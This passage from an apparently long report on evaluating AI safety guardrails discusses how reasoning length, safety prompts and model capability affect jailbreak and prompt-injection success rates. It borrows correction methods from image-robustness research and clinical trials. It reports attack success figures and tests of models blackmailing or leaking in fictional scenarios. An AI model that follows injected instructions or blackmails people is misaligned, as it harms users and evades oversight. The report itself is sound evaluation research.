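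Longer reasoning is more likely to reveal something forbidden, partly because of simple probability. If each token has a small chance p of doing so, the chance that at least one of L tokens does is 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p at one in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues accept that a model usually does no harm if it considers an injected instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it, but a password or dangerous instructions are harmful even if they appear only in the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can use tools while it reasons. In a simulated test with tool use during reasoning, one model's resistance to unsafe tool calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. A reasoning model's safety score therefore depends on whether the evaluator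 counts only the final answer.

### Results from 2026

Newer models do not show a consistent benefit from reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports prompt injection tests in which the model operated a computer through its screen while an adaptive attacker tried to divert it. The card gives results with and without extended thinking (Anthropic's name for longer reasoning), and with and without added safeguards.

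| | Attack success, one attempt | Attack success within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Extended thinking only | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Safeguards only | 10.0% | 64.3% |
| Both | 9.7% | 57.1% |

Attack success on a single attempt falls by half between the first and last rows. The safeguards achieved nearly all of this reduction without extended thinking, but a comparison of only those two rows would not show that. The percentages for 200 attempts are consistent with a test of 14 scenarios, in which case extended thinking made a difference of one scenario, with or without the safeguards.

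For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model in the same document, extended thinking lowered the success rate of single-attempt attacks from 31.6% to 18.3% in coding but raised it from 19.0% to 41.8% in computer use.

In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reported attack success rates in coding for newer models, based on 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Thinking lowered attack success from 3.61% to 2.68% for Claude Opus 5 and raised it from 0.15% to 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. For Opus 5, attackers succeeded at least once in 29 scenarios without thinking and 27 with it. For Sonnet 5, they did so in 4 without thinking and 7 with it. Differences this small could be chance. Without thinking, a separate check on tool results reduced attack success against Opus 5 from 3.61% to 0.42%, a much larger effect.

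Reasoning has sometimes made open models less safe when they receive harmful requests. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that, with no jailbreak applied, turning on thinking mode lowered the safety rate of Qwen3-8B from 75.6% to 52.0% and that of Pangu-Embedded-7B from 99.8% to 75.0%. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on R1-Onevision, an open model that reasons about text and images. Attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time with normal reasoning, 57.8% with shortened reasoning and 62.0% with none.

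If a developer added a good safety prompt to one of these models and switched on thinking in the same release, the harm from thinking could cancel some of the prompt's benefit. Evaluating both changes together could therefore hide a guardrail's benefit instead of exaggerating it.

### Guardrails that reason

The same issue arises when the guardrail does the reasoning. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two guardrails from the same small Llama model, using the same 127,465 examples and the same schedule. One learned to write out its reasoning before its verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. The reasoning guardrail had an F1 score of 81.35 out of 100 and the other had 81.42, where F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

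This comparison matches the guardrails' training but not the computation they use to reach a verdict. The reasoning guardrail writes many more tokens per verdict, which should have helped it, yet it did no better. Regenerating the reasoning in such a guardrail changed the final verdict on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the verdict was usually fixed before the model wrote its reasoning. Na limits the conclusion to guardrails trained to reason in this way and adds that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve results.

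General models used as detectors gave a similar result. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every model tested had a higher F1 score with thinking off. When on, thinking was limited to a budget of 1,024 tokens for the Claude and Gemini models and the "low" setting for GPT models.

*RealGuard* (2026), however, provides some evidence that extra computation may help a guardrail slightly even where written reasoning does not. Its guardrail reasons through additional internal steps without writing any text. With matched starting models and training settings, it did better than guardrails trained only on verdicts. It also beat guardrails trained to write out their reasons, by 0.65, 1.63 and 1.41 points at three model sizes.

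None of these three comparisons gives both guardrails the same token budget at inference. They can show whether reasoning improves a guardrail, but not whether a guardrail with safety instructions would beat one that reasons at the same length without them.

### Matching the computation

To separate the effect of a safety rule from the effect of the extra reasoning that comes with it, an evaluator needs a control system with the same reasoning budget but no rule. In an invented example, a developer adds a safety rule to the prompt that also makes the model reason for longer, and attack success falls from 40% to 10%. The control keeps the longer reasoning but replaces the rule with a neutral instruction of the same length, such as one to check that the answer is complete. If attack success in the control is 25%, reasoning alone accounts for 15 points of the fall, and adding the rule to it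 accounts for the other 15. A factorial experiment would also test the rule with the original amount of reasoning, to show whether the rule depends on the extra reasoning to work.

The control has to match the amount of reasoning the models actually do. A model with a limit of 16,000 tokens may stop after 300, and a safety rule may lead the model to write more. Evaluators can record the tokens used in each condition or force the length, as Wu and colleagues did. They should also record the length under attack, because Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes get a model to reason less, which makes other attacks easier.

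Giving a guardrail and its control equal token counts is not always enough. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three methods: one long line of reasoning, a vote among several complete answers, and a search through partial answers. These methods fail in different ways, so a guardrail that takes a vote among five answers needs a control that does the same.

If the guardrail and its control use models of different sizes, computation is a better measure than tokens. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) estimates computation as roughly two operations per active parameter per token. By that formula, an 8-billion-parameter guardrail that processes 800 tokens performs about 12.8 trillion operations. A 1-billion-parameter control would have to process 6,400 tokens to perform as many.

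Switching a model's thinking off is a convenient control, but it can fail in several ways:

- **The model may still reason.** *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that models with a thinking switch gave longer answers in their "no-think" mode than ordinary models did, with traces of reasoning in them.
- **The switch may change other things.** In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), it also affected the output format and how the system allocated tokens. The paper reports that one apparent interaction between thinking and a defense did not recur when the researchers repeated the test.
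- **The setting may be wrong.** Anthropic's September system card corrects earlier tests of Claude 5 models, in which runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default had changed.
- **The switch may not exist.** Users of Anthropic's programming interface can't turn thinking off for Claude Fable 5.1.

Removing a written rule leaves the model's safety training in place, and the model can still apply that training when it reasons for longer. The control therefore measures only the effect of the written rule. Measuring the effect of the training requires testing a version of the same model without it at the same token budgets. Wu and colleagues included the STAR-1 models, which are versions of DeepSeek's R1 models with additional safety training. At any given token budget, the gap between a STAR-1 model and its R1 original estimates what that additional training contributed.

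## Do safety scores track general capability, and can they be corrected for it?

A control with matched reasoning or a matched backbone requires new test runs, which readers of a published report usually can't do. They could instead try to adjust the published scores. If safety scores rose predictably with some measure of general capability, a reader could estimate the safety gain expected from a system's capability gain alone and credit the guardrail with only the rest.

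### A capability score from twelve benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely common safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title is their word for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. They tested 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that all benchmarks counted on the same scale.
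2. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. This sum, the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variation in the table. Its value for a model is that model's capability score. The scores ran from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B down to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same, −100% if the order is reversed, and near zero if the rankings are unrelated.

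Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The researchers call any correlation below 40% low.

| Safety benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
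| Three jailbreak sets | resists more attacks | −28.4%, −31.4%, −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | seldom repeats the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| Hazardous knowledge (chemistry, computer security, biology) | knows less that could help with weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1%, −86.0%, −87.5% |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores track capability about as closely as math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, track each other (81.5%). A developer could expect to raise a model's score on either benchmark just by training a larger model. The tests of hazardous knowledge are ordinary knowledge tests with the score reversed, so a model that knows more scores lower.

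On the jailbreak sets, the more capable models resisted somewhat less, but the tendency is weak. Even if the 26 models were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about 39% in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the three correlations does. The models are not independent, since they come from eight developers and eight of the 26 belong to a single series, Qwen 1.5.

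A safety benchmark's subject is a poor guide to how strongly its scores correlate with general capability. ANLI, a set of language puzzles that people wrote to fool earlier models, is classed with the jailbreak sets as a test of robustness to attack, but its correlation with capability is 81.5%. For BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation is −37.3% on questions that leave out the information needed to answer them and 76.8% on questions that include it. Ren and colleagues conclude that new safety benchmarks should come with a measured capability correlation, because arguments about what a benchmark ought to measure predicted the correlations poorly.

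### Recalculations with newer models

Those figures come from models such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which are now several generations old. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. The main patterns were similar in models from before and after October 2024.

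Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial model releases.

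Behavior under attack or temptation has a weaker and less stable relationship with capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, into a capability score for models released in 2024 and 2025. The score had a rank correlation of +0.60 with success at retail customer-service tasks. They then compared the score with two kinds of safe behavior, and later repeated both comparisons with more models.

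| Safe behavior | First set of models | Expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |

Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the data don't show that newer models behave differently. A correlation from 21 models is uncertain, and one from fewer models is even more so. For one safety measure, the share of harmless agent records that a model correctly labels as harmless, the correlation with MMLU was 0.85 in the first nine models and 0.16 in 20.

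Results on prompt injection are similar. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which people attacked 13 models. The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance (p = 0.3). The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) plots GPQA scores against results from an earlier competition and finds an R² of 0.097. In both competitions, GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which apparently describes the same earlier competition, reports that attacks succeeded at substantially different rates on o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of comparable capability.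 *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a ranking of general quality based on users' votes.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) found a much closer relationship. In its experiments, language models attacked 29 target models, rewriting each jailbreak up to 25 times. More capable targets were harder to break, and a curve based on capability fitted the results well (R² = 0.83) with four early Llama models excluded. The 2024 jailbreak results, which came from fixed prompts, showed the opposite trend. Panfilov and colleagues also gave every target the same safety prompt. More capable models may have followed it better, in which case the curve partly describes the combined effect of capability and a guardrail.

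### Differences between models and changes to one model

Even a strong correlation across models would not measure the effect of adding a guardrail to one of them, because models from different developers differ in much more than capability. Suppose developer A invests heavily in safety training and developer B does not. A's two models score 60 and 70 on capability and resist 80% and 85% of attacks. B's two models score 75 and 85 and resist 40% and 45%. For each developer, the model that scores 10 points higher on capability resists 5 percentage points more attacks. Across all four models, however, the rank correlation between capability and resistance is −0.6.

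The prompt injection competition shows a milder version of this pattern. In the Claude 4.5 family, attack success fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from different developers, both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The Claude pattern does not hold for every developer. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between capability and safety separately for six developers and found that the signs varied, with averages of +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks and −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks.

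A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much a safety score changes with capability. ETHICS correlates with capability at 82.2%, but adjusting an ETHICS score for capability requires knowing how many points to expect from ten points of capability. Ren and colleagues therefore look at the slope as well, and consider a benchmark most open to misuse when its correlation and slope are both high.

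Conversely, a benchmark that follows capability closely can still be a good test of a guardrail, as long as the backbone stays the same. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A popular measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. In its simplest form, it is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

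Here c is the stated confidence and p is the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. The first part measures calibration. The second gets smaller as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another always states 90% and is right 80% of the time, which gives 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. The second model has the better Brier score despite its worse calibration. In a comparison of chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a 20.1% correlation. But if a researcher adjusts only a single model's stated confidence and not its answers, any change in the Brier score comes from calibration.

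Ren and colleagues know this and still prefer benchmarks that correlate weakly with general capability. They argue that a rule such as "compare only on the same model" is easy to ignore, and that once a benchmark becomes popular, developers will raise their scores in whatever way is easiest. That worry about incentives is reasonable, but it doesn't make a highly correlated benchmark less accurate for an evaluator who keeps the backbone fixed.

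### A low correlation is no proof of quality

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Random scores would also have a correlation of about zero. A low correlation can come from a real difference between safety and capability, from noise, or from a test on which most models get the same score. Wang and colleagues first measured jailbreak resistance with a single role-play prompt, and 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test couldn't rank those 11 against each other, however much their capability differed. When they averaged over three jailbreak prompts instead, no model had a perfect score.

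A low correlation can also come from the way answers are scored. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for refusal, reasoning and reading comprehension. They could predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked models from whether both used a language model as judge. Once they accounted for this, knowing that two benchmarks covered the same subject did not improve the prediction. A jailbreak benchmark with an automated judge may therefore differ from a multiple-choice knowledge test partly because of the judge. Strictness is another possible cause, since a weak model that refuses everything will resist jailbreaks well.

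A safety test can also be useful when its scores have a high negative correlation with capability. Scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests correlate with capability as strongly as ETHICS scores do, but in the opposite direction, so a developer can't raise them by making a model more capable. These tests are suitable for evaluating methods that remove dangerous knowledge, provided an ordinary knowledge test shows that the model has kept its other knowledge.

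### Effective and relative robustness

Researchers in image classification had already devised a correction for a similar problem. A classifier trained on one collection of photographs usually does worse on photographs collected differently. Developers would propose a method to make classifiers more robust and show that accuracy on the second collection had gone up, but often accuracy on the first had gone up too.

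*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with two classifiers. The first gets 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the harder one, and the second gets 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the harder test but loses 14 points between the tests, compared with 5 for the first.

To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues took 78 classifiers that had ordinary training and plotted each one's accuracy on the harder test against its accuracy on the ordinary test. The points lay close to a line after a logit transformation, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line gives a baseline β(x), the accuracy to expect on the harder test from a classifier that scores x on the ordinary one. The effective robustness of a classifier f is its distance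 above or below that baseline:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ is accuracy on the harder test. A classifier with no special robustness has ρ = 0. Relative robustness is the plain before-and-after change when a robustness method turns a classifier f into a new version f′:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful method needs both effective robustness (ρ) and relative robustness (τ) to be positive. If only τ is positive, the new version does better on the harder test, but no better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. If only ρ is positive, the method may have made the classifier worse on both the ordinary and the harder test. For example, on a test of whether classifiers stay correct from one video frame to the next, classifiers trained to resist tiny pixel changes had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but relative robustness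 averaged −8.5 points for the architecture on which the paper reports the before-and-after change.

Most of the robustness methods examined provided little or no effective robustness on natural photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, and even that did not always work.

### Carrying the correction over to guardrails

For a guardrail, the ordinary score is a capability score and the harder score is attack resistance (100% minus the attack success rate). The baseline comes from models without the guardrail. In an invented example, a new release includes a guardrail, and its capability score rises from 60 to 70 while its attack resistance rises from 55% to 68%. Undefended models with a capability score of 70 resist 65% of attacks on average. The relative gain is 68 − 55 = 13 points, and the effective gain is 68 − 65 = 3 points. If resistance had risen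 only to 63%, the relative gain would be 8 points and the effective gain −2. The system would be safer than before, but the improvement could not be credited to the guardrail.

The three points count as a gain only if the system started on the baseline. The definitions above imply that

τ = [β(capability after) − β(capability before)] + [ρ after − ρ before]

If undefended models with a capability of 60 average 55, the system began on the baseline, and the 13-point gain divides into 10 points from capability and 3 from the guardrail. If those models average only 50, the system began 5 points above the baseline and ended 3 above it, so capability contributed 15 points and the guardrail −2. The final effective robustness is 3 points in both cases, so reporting it alone hides this difference.

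The calculation also depends on how tightly models cluster around the baseline. On the image test where the baseline fit best, ordinary accuracy predicted nearly all of the variation between classifiers. For resistance to prompt injection, the R² of 0.097 means that the standard deviation around the baseline is still 95% of the original (√(1 − 0.097) = 0.95). If the resistance of undefended models has a standard deviation of 15 points, accounting for capability reduces it only to about 14. Even with the R² of 0.83 from the jailbreak experiments, the remaining standard deviation would be about 6 points, twice the effective gain in the example.

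Some of this scatter cancels out if the defended system uses the same model as before, because the model's usual distance from the baseline is included in both scores. A correction would be most useful when a release also replaces the model, but in that case this part of the scatter remains.

### The choice of reference models

Taori and colleagues could clearly define an ordinary classifier as one trained on the standard photographs without any robustness method. Almost all released chat models, however, have had some safety training, so a baseline drawn from them reflects a typical amount of safety training rather than none, and that amount varies by developer.

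Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models that were far harder to break than their capability suggested, probably because of heavy safety tuning. Excluding them is sensible for a baseline of lightly defended models, but including them would raise the expected resistance at the low end of the capability range and flatten the curve. Any guardrail that came with a capability gain would then get more of the credit for increased resistance.

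In an extreme case, the choice of reference models can make the correction increase the measured gain instead of reducing it. On the 2024 jailbreak sets, more capable models resisted less. If undefended models averaged 55 at a capability of 60 and 52 at a capability of 70, the guardrail in the example would have an effective gain of 68 − 52 = 16 points, more than the 13 points by which resistance rose. The larger figure is reasonable because the guardrail also made up for a weakness that came with capability. But a developer who could choose between this baseline and the earlier one could report a gain of either 3 points or 16.

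The baseline and the guardrail also have to be tested with the same attacks, because Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attack methods moved the whole curve. The way a test was built can also put a bend in the line. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 score almost nothing on it, and above that level scores climb steeply. A set of jailbreaks chosen because they beat one chat model could produce a similar bend, and a straight baseline would then be misleading for models near it.

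### Differing training data

The correction assumes that the ordinary test matches every model's training data equally well. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet, a labeled photo collection, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos. Each group appeared more robust when the ordinary test came from the other group's training dataset. A model does relatively badly on an ordinary test that doesn't match its training, so the baseline predicts too low a score for it on the harder test, and the gap between its predicted and actual scores looks like robustness.

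Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use an ordinary test for each kind of training data and predict the harder score from both:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b

Here x and y are the two ordinary scores, and the constants w₁, w₂ and b come from fitting the equation to the reference models. Models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points when ImageNet was the only ordinary test and 0.00 when the equation included both tests. Adding the second test also raised the baseline's R² on one of the harder tests from 0.216 to 0.982.

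Guardrails that involve training raise the same problem. If an evaluator measured the capability of Mu and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model with a general knowledge quiz, the quiz might not measure what the model gained from practice with tools. The evaluator would then credit the guardrail with any resistance to attacks that came from better tool use. A second capability score, for completing agent tasks without attacks, would help. Neither score can replace the other, because the correlation between knowledge and task success in Wang and colleagues' data was only +0.60.

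Shi and colleagues point out that their method requires full knowledge of each model's training data. Developers of commercial language models seldom publish that data, so outside evaluators can add more capability scores but can't be sure they have covered everything that changed.

### Scores near the ceiling

A guardrail can add at most two points to the score of a system that already resists 98% of attacks. *JT-Safe* (2025) compares a 35-billion-parameter language model with a version trained differently to make it safer. The score on the Flames safety benchmark rose only 1.4 points, from 97.98 to 99.38, but if the score is read as a percentage of safe answers, unsafe answers fell by about 70%.

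On the logit scale, the same change is about 1.2 units, roughly twice the 0.55 units between 55% and 68%. Percentage points and logits can therefore rank two guardrails in opposite orders. Both scales are valid, but an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results. Logits also exaggerate small differences near 100%, where a few answers can change the result substantially, and the logit of 100% itself is infinite. When many reference models score 100%, as with the single role-play prompt, the baseline flattens there and the correction can no longer separate a strong guardrail from a weak one. The only real remedy is a harder set of attacks.

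### When the guardrail changes the capability score

A guardrail can change the capability score directly, but the correction assumes that capability varies independently of the guardrail. A filter that blocks ordinary tasks lowers the capability score, which lowers the baseline and makes the guardrail look better.

A guardrail that halts runs at random can show both a relative gain and an effective gain in safety, even though it doesn't detect attacks. Suppose a system completes 60% of ordinary tasks and resists 55% of attacks, and the guardrail halts one run in six. Task completion falls to 50%. Attack success also falls by a sixth, from 45% to 37.5%, so resistance rises to 62.5%, a relative gain of 7.5 points. If undefended models that complete 50% of ordinary tasks resist 45% of attacks, the effective gain is 17.5 points.

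This can't happen as easily with image classifiers, because a classifier that stops answering is marked wrong on both tests, whereas an agent that does nothing is counted as resisting the attack. Utility under attack is a closer equivalent of accuracy on the harder test, because it also requires the agent to finish the user's job. Suppose undefended models keep three quarters of their ordinary completion rate under attack. A system that completes 60% of ordinary tasks would then complete 45% under attack, and one that completes 50% would complete 37.5%. The random stopper reduces utility under attack from 45% to 37.5%, so its relative gain is −7.5 points and its effective gain is zero, as they should be.

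An evaluator could also avoid the false credit by measuring capability on the backbone alone, with the guardrail switched off. This works for a filter, but not for a reminder that helps the agent keep track of its task. Switching off the reminder removes that help from the capability measurement, so the calculation attributes all of the extra resistance to the safety component. This approach is also impossible with safety training, because that can't be switched off.

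Safety training can itself change capability, which further complicates the correction. Statisticians call this problem adjusting for a post-treatment variable. The safer version in *JT-Safe* also scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with 65.1 compared with 60.1. If an unrelated change in training caused that rise, a reader should subtract its expected effect on safety. If the safety training caused it, subtracting would remove part of what that training achieved, so the right choice depends on whether the reader wants the training's total effect or only the part that didn't come through capability. A reader can't tell from the published scores which of these caused the rise.

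Of the two models' base versions, which come from an earlier stage of training, the safer one scored higher on Flames (84.4 compared with 80.7) but lower on MMLU-Pro (49.8 compared with 54.1). If the baseline rises with capability, correcting for it would increase the safety gain at this earlier stage and reduce it at the later one. To find out which changes in training affected which scores, the developers would have to train versions that differ in only one of those changes.

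## How do clinical trials handle treatments that come bundled?

Patients in a clinical trial often receive more than the treatment being tested, and the extra care can differ between groups. Clinical researchers have several ways to keep this difference from distorting the result, and most of them also work for guardrail evaluations.

### Co-interventions and performance bias

Suppose a trial randomly assigns people with depression to either therapy or a waiting list. The people in therapy see a clinician every week, which also makes it easier for them to get antidepressants. If more of them recover, the cause could be the therapy, the drugs or both. The antidepressants are a co-intervention, because the therapy group receives more of them and they could change the outcome. Metapsy's *Deviations from intended interventions*, a guide to judging psychotherapy trials, gives this example and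 also describes people on a waiting list who look for therapy elsewhere, which would make the tested therapy seem less effective than it is.

Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, publishes a standard tool called RoB 2 for judging the risk of bias in randomized trials. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) explains how to use it. One of the tool's five categories covers differences between the treatment a trial intended and what patients actually received. These include extra treatments outside the trial's plan, poor delivery of the planned treatment, and patients who stop taking it. Performance bias is an older name for the errors that result.

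Randomization doesn't prevent performance bias, because the groups can still receive different care after treatment begins. On average, it balances the groups' prognoses only before treatment, including the effects of factors that nobody measured. Higgins and colleagues give the example of doctors who monitor patients on a new treatment more often than patients on standard care. Closer monitoring might catch complications early, and the benefit would look like an effect of the new treatment.

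They make an exception for monitoring that was intended as part of the new treatment. The trial then correctly measures the combined effect of the treatment and the monitoring, but it can't show what each contributed. The same is true of a before-and-after test when a release deliberately combines a filter with a stronger model.

Unintended extras can also enter a guardrail evaluation. A developer might spend weeks fixing failed tool calls in the defended system but test the undefended one without any fixes. The defended system would then have an advantage that is not part of the guardrail, much like the patients whose doctors watched them more closely.

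### Evidence from cardiovascular trials

*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (Bührer, Del Giovane and colleagues, 2023) examined 164 drug trials published in five leading medical journals between 2011 and 2021. The trials counted events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths, and nearly all had more than 800 participants. The co-interventions were other drugs that lower cardiovascular risk, such as statins and blood pressure drugs. An adequate report had to give each group's use of these drugs after randomization or state that use was balanced. About three quarters of the reports were inadequate, and 89 contained no information on co-interventions.

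Trials with inadequate reporting had results that were 8% more favorable, measured by the odds of benefit (ratio of odds ratios 1.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15, from the 162 trials with enough data). An odds ratio below 1 means that bad outcomes were less likely with the treatment. If a drug's well-reported trials had an odds ratio of 0.90, we would expect its inadequately reported trials to have one of about 0.83 (0.90 ÷ 1.08).

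The result is an association and doesn't show that co-interventions caused the difference. Bührer and colleagues acknowledge that trials with poor reporting may have had other weaknesses that inflated their results. They also couldn't compare trials with balanced and unbalanced co-interventions, because most reports lacked the necessary figures. The evidence is also statistically weak, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.14 after adjustment for inadequate blinding.

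Two individual trials give another reason for caution, because the imbalance in statin use would have made the treatment look worse. In a trial of fenofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, 17% of the placebo group also took statins, compared with 8% of the fenofibrate group. The statins may have hidden part of fenofibrate's benefit. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy, 22% of the placebo group and 18% of the hormone group took statins. Adjusting for this changed the hazard ratio for coronary disease only from 0.99 to 0.96. A co-intervention can therefore make a treatment look better or worse, or barely change the result. In guardrail evaluations, the defended system usually gets the additional changes, so they are more likely to make the guardrail look better than it is. A change that makes the backbone easier to attack would do the opposite.

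### Blinding, placebos and attention controls

In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the people treating them know who is receiving which treatment, so they have no reason to seek or provide extra care for one group. Drug trials do this with a placebo, an inactive pill that looks like the drug. Surgical trials sometimes use a sham procedure, in which the surgeon makes the incision but leaves out the step being tested.

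Blinding can fail if patients recognize a drug by its side effects. Some trials therefore use an active placebo, which causes similar side effects without treating the disease. Even when blinding succeeds, the groups may receive different care. The fenofibrate trial was double-blind, yet statin use differed between the groups by a factor of two, perhaps because doctors prescribed statins to patients whose blood tests were still poor. When blinding is impossible, as in a comparison of surgery with drugs, Higgins and colleagues suggest strict rules on what other treatments patients may receive.

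The people who measure the outcome should also be blind to the treatment. This matters most when assessing the outcome requires judgment, such as how depressed a patient seems, and least when the outcome is a plain fact such as death.

A placebo pill can't imitate psychotherapy, so researchers sometimes use an attention control. Patients in the control group spend the same number of hours with a sympathetic listener who doesn't use the therapy's techniques. Comparing therapy with a waiting list measures the effect of everything the therapy provides, including company and a weekly routine, while comparing it with an attention control measures mainly the effect of the techniques.

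In an add-on design, every patient receives the same standard treatment and only one group also receives the new one. Since both groups receive the standard treatment, it can't explain a difference between them. But if the standard treatment works very well, the new one has little left to improve. Shavit's pilot with GPT-5.2 had this problem because the undefended agent already resisted all 20 injections.

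### Taking a therapy apart

Many psychotherapies are bundles. To find out which parts matter, researchers run dismantling studies, which compare a full therapy with a version that lacks one part. Additive studies compare an existing therapy with a version that has an extra part.

The best-known example is a trial by Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues (1996), *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression*. The full treatment had three parts: behavioral activation, which gets patients to do more; training in how to deal with automatic negative thoughts; and work on the core beliefs behind those thoughts. The researchers randomly assigned 150 outpatients to activation alone, activation plus the work on automatic thoughts, or the full treatment. All three groups did about equally well, both at the end of treatment and later, which was surprising because the therapy's founders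 considered the work on core beliefs to be the active ingredient.

Ahn and Wampold (2001), in *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, combined 27 comparisons of this kind from the 1990s. The average difference between larger and smaller treatment packages was −0.20 standard deviations (written as d), slightly favoring the smaller packages, with a 95% interval of −0.54 to 0.15. They concluded that a therapy's specific ingredients are not responsible for its benefits.

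That conclusion is too strong, because most of the studies were too small to detect the effect of one ingredient. As Bell, Marcus and Goodlad (2013) explain in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?*, therapies beat placebo treatments by about 0.48 on average, and a single ingredient should contribute less than that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d, a study needs roughly 16/d² patients in each group. If an ingredient contributes 0.24, half of the whole effect, the study needs more than 250 patients per group. The component studies they collected averaged 23 per group, enough to detect only a difference of 0.84 or more. Jacobson's trial, with about 50 per group, had about a 20% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24.

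Bell and colleagues combined 66 studies with 3,244 participants to get around the small samples. Removing an ingredient made no significant difference. Adding one improved the targeted problem by 0.14 at the end of treatment and 0.28 at follow-up. The researchers' expectations may explain some of the difference. People usually add an ingredient because they believe in it, but many of the studies that removed the eye movements from eye-movement therapy, a trauma treatment, seem to have been designed to show that the movements were useless. Results could differ in a similar way between developers testing their own guardrails and critics testing someone else's.

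Even if a large dismantling study found no difference between its groups, it wouldn't show that techniques in general are useless, because both groups still receive the remaining ones. Removing a component also removes any benefit it had in combination with the others, and only a factorial experiment can measure that benefit separately. *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression* (Furukawa, van Luenen and colleagues, 2021) uses a newer approach, combining individual patients' records from many trials to estimate the effect of each component.

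### A trial of a guarded AI tutor

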